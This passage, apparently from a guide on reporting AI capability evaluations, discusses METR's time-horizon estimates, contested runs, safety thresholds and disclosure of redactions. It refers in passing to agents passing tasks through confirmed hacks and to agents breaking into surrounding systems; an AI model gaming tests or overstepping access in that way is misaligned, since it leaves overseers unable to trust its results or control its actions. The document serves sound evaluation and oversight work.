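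METR publishes a time horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it trusts. It warns readers not to treat its list as complete, and the list omits some recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR has limited capacity, so readers can infer little about a model from a missing estimate. An evaluator who withholds a score because of contested runs should say so and still publish the counts of verdicts. Otherwise the models with the most suspicious runs could be left out of the comparison. The charter is a good place to set the conditions for withholding a score, before anyone knows which models will meet them.

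### Stating whether a model crosses a safety threshold

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above some limit. Whether the agent in the two-length example needs those safeguards depends on the limit.

| Limit | Result | What the evaluator can say |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Above it with any number of contested runs accepted | The estimate crosses the threshold under every defensible rule |
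| 40 hours | Above it only with seven or eight accepted | The answer depends on the contested runs, and the tipping point is seven of eight |
| 1,000 hours | Below it with any number accepted | The estimate does not cross the threshold under any defensible rule |

The evaluator has to say which rules count as defensible, and the list should come from the charter. The list depends on the concern behind the threshold. A rule that accepts a confirmed hack is not defensible if the concern is whether an agent can do long engineering projects. But some hacks are the evidence the evaluator needs when the concern is what the agent can achieve by any means, including breaking into the systems around it.

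Even when the rules agree, the estimate has sampling error. An estimate of 7.3 hours from 60 runs is above a six-hour limit, but its uncertainty interval would almost certainly extend below six hours. The evaluator should give the interval under each rule and say whether it lies entirely on one side of the limit. When the answer depends on the contested runs, a cautious developer can apply the safeguards until someone has repaired the tasks and rerun the agent.

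Other evidence can sometimes settle the question, as it did when METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. METR relied partly on benchmark results from OpenAI, and contested passes may affect those too. An evaluator who relies on such results should say who reviewed them and how.

Whether a model has crossed a threshold is also separate from whether it is dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reporting only "low risk" would have left out the second judgment.

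Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from that review, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. An evaluator who cannot publish the logs of contested runs should negotiate for at least the same right to disclose, so that readers know when a threshold decision rests on evidence they cannot see.
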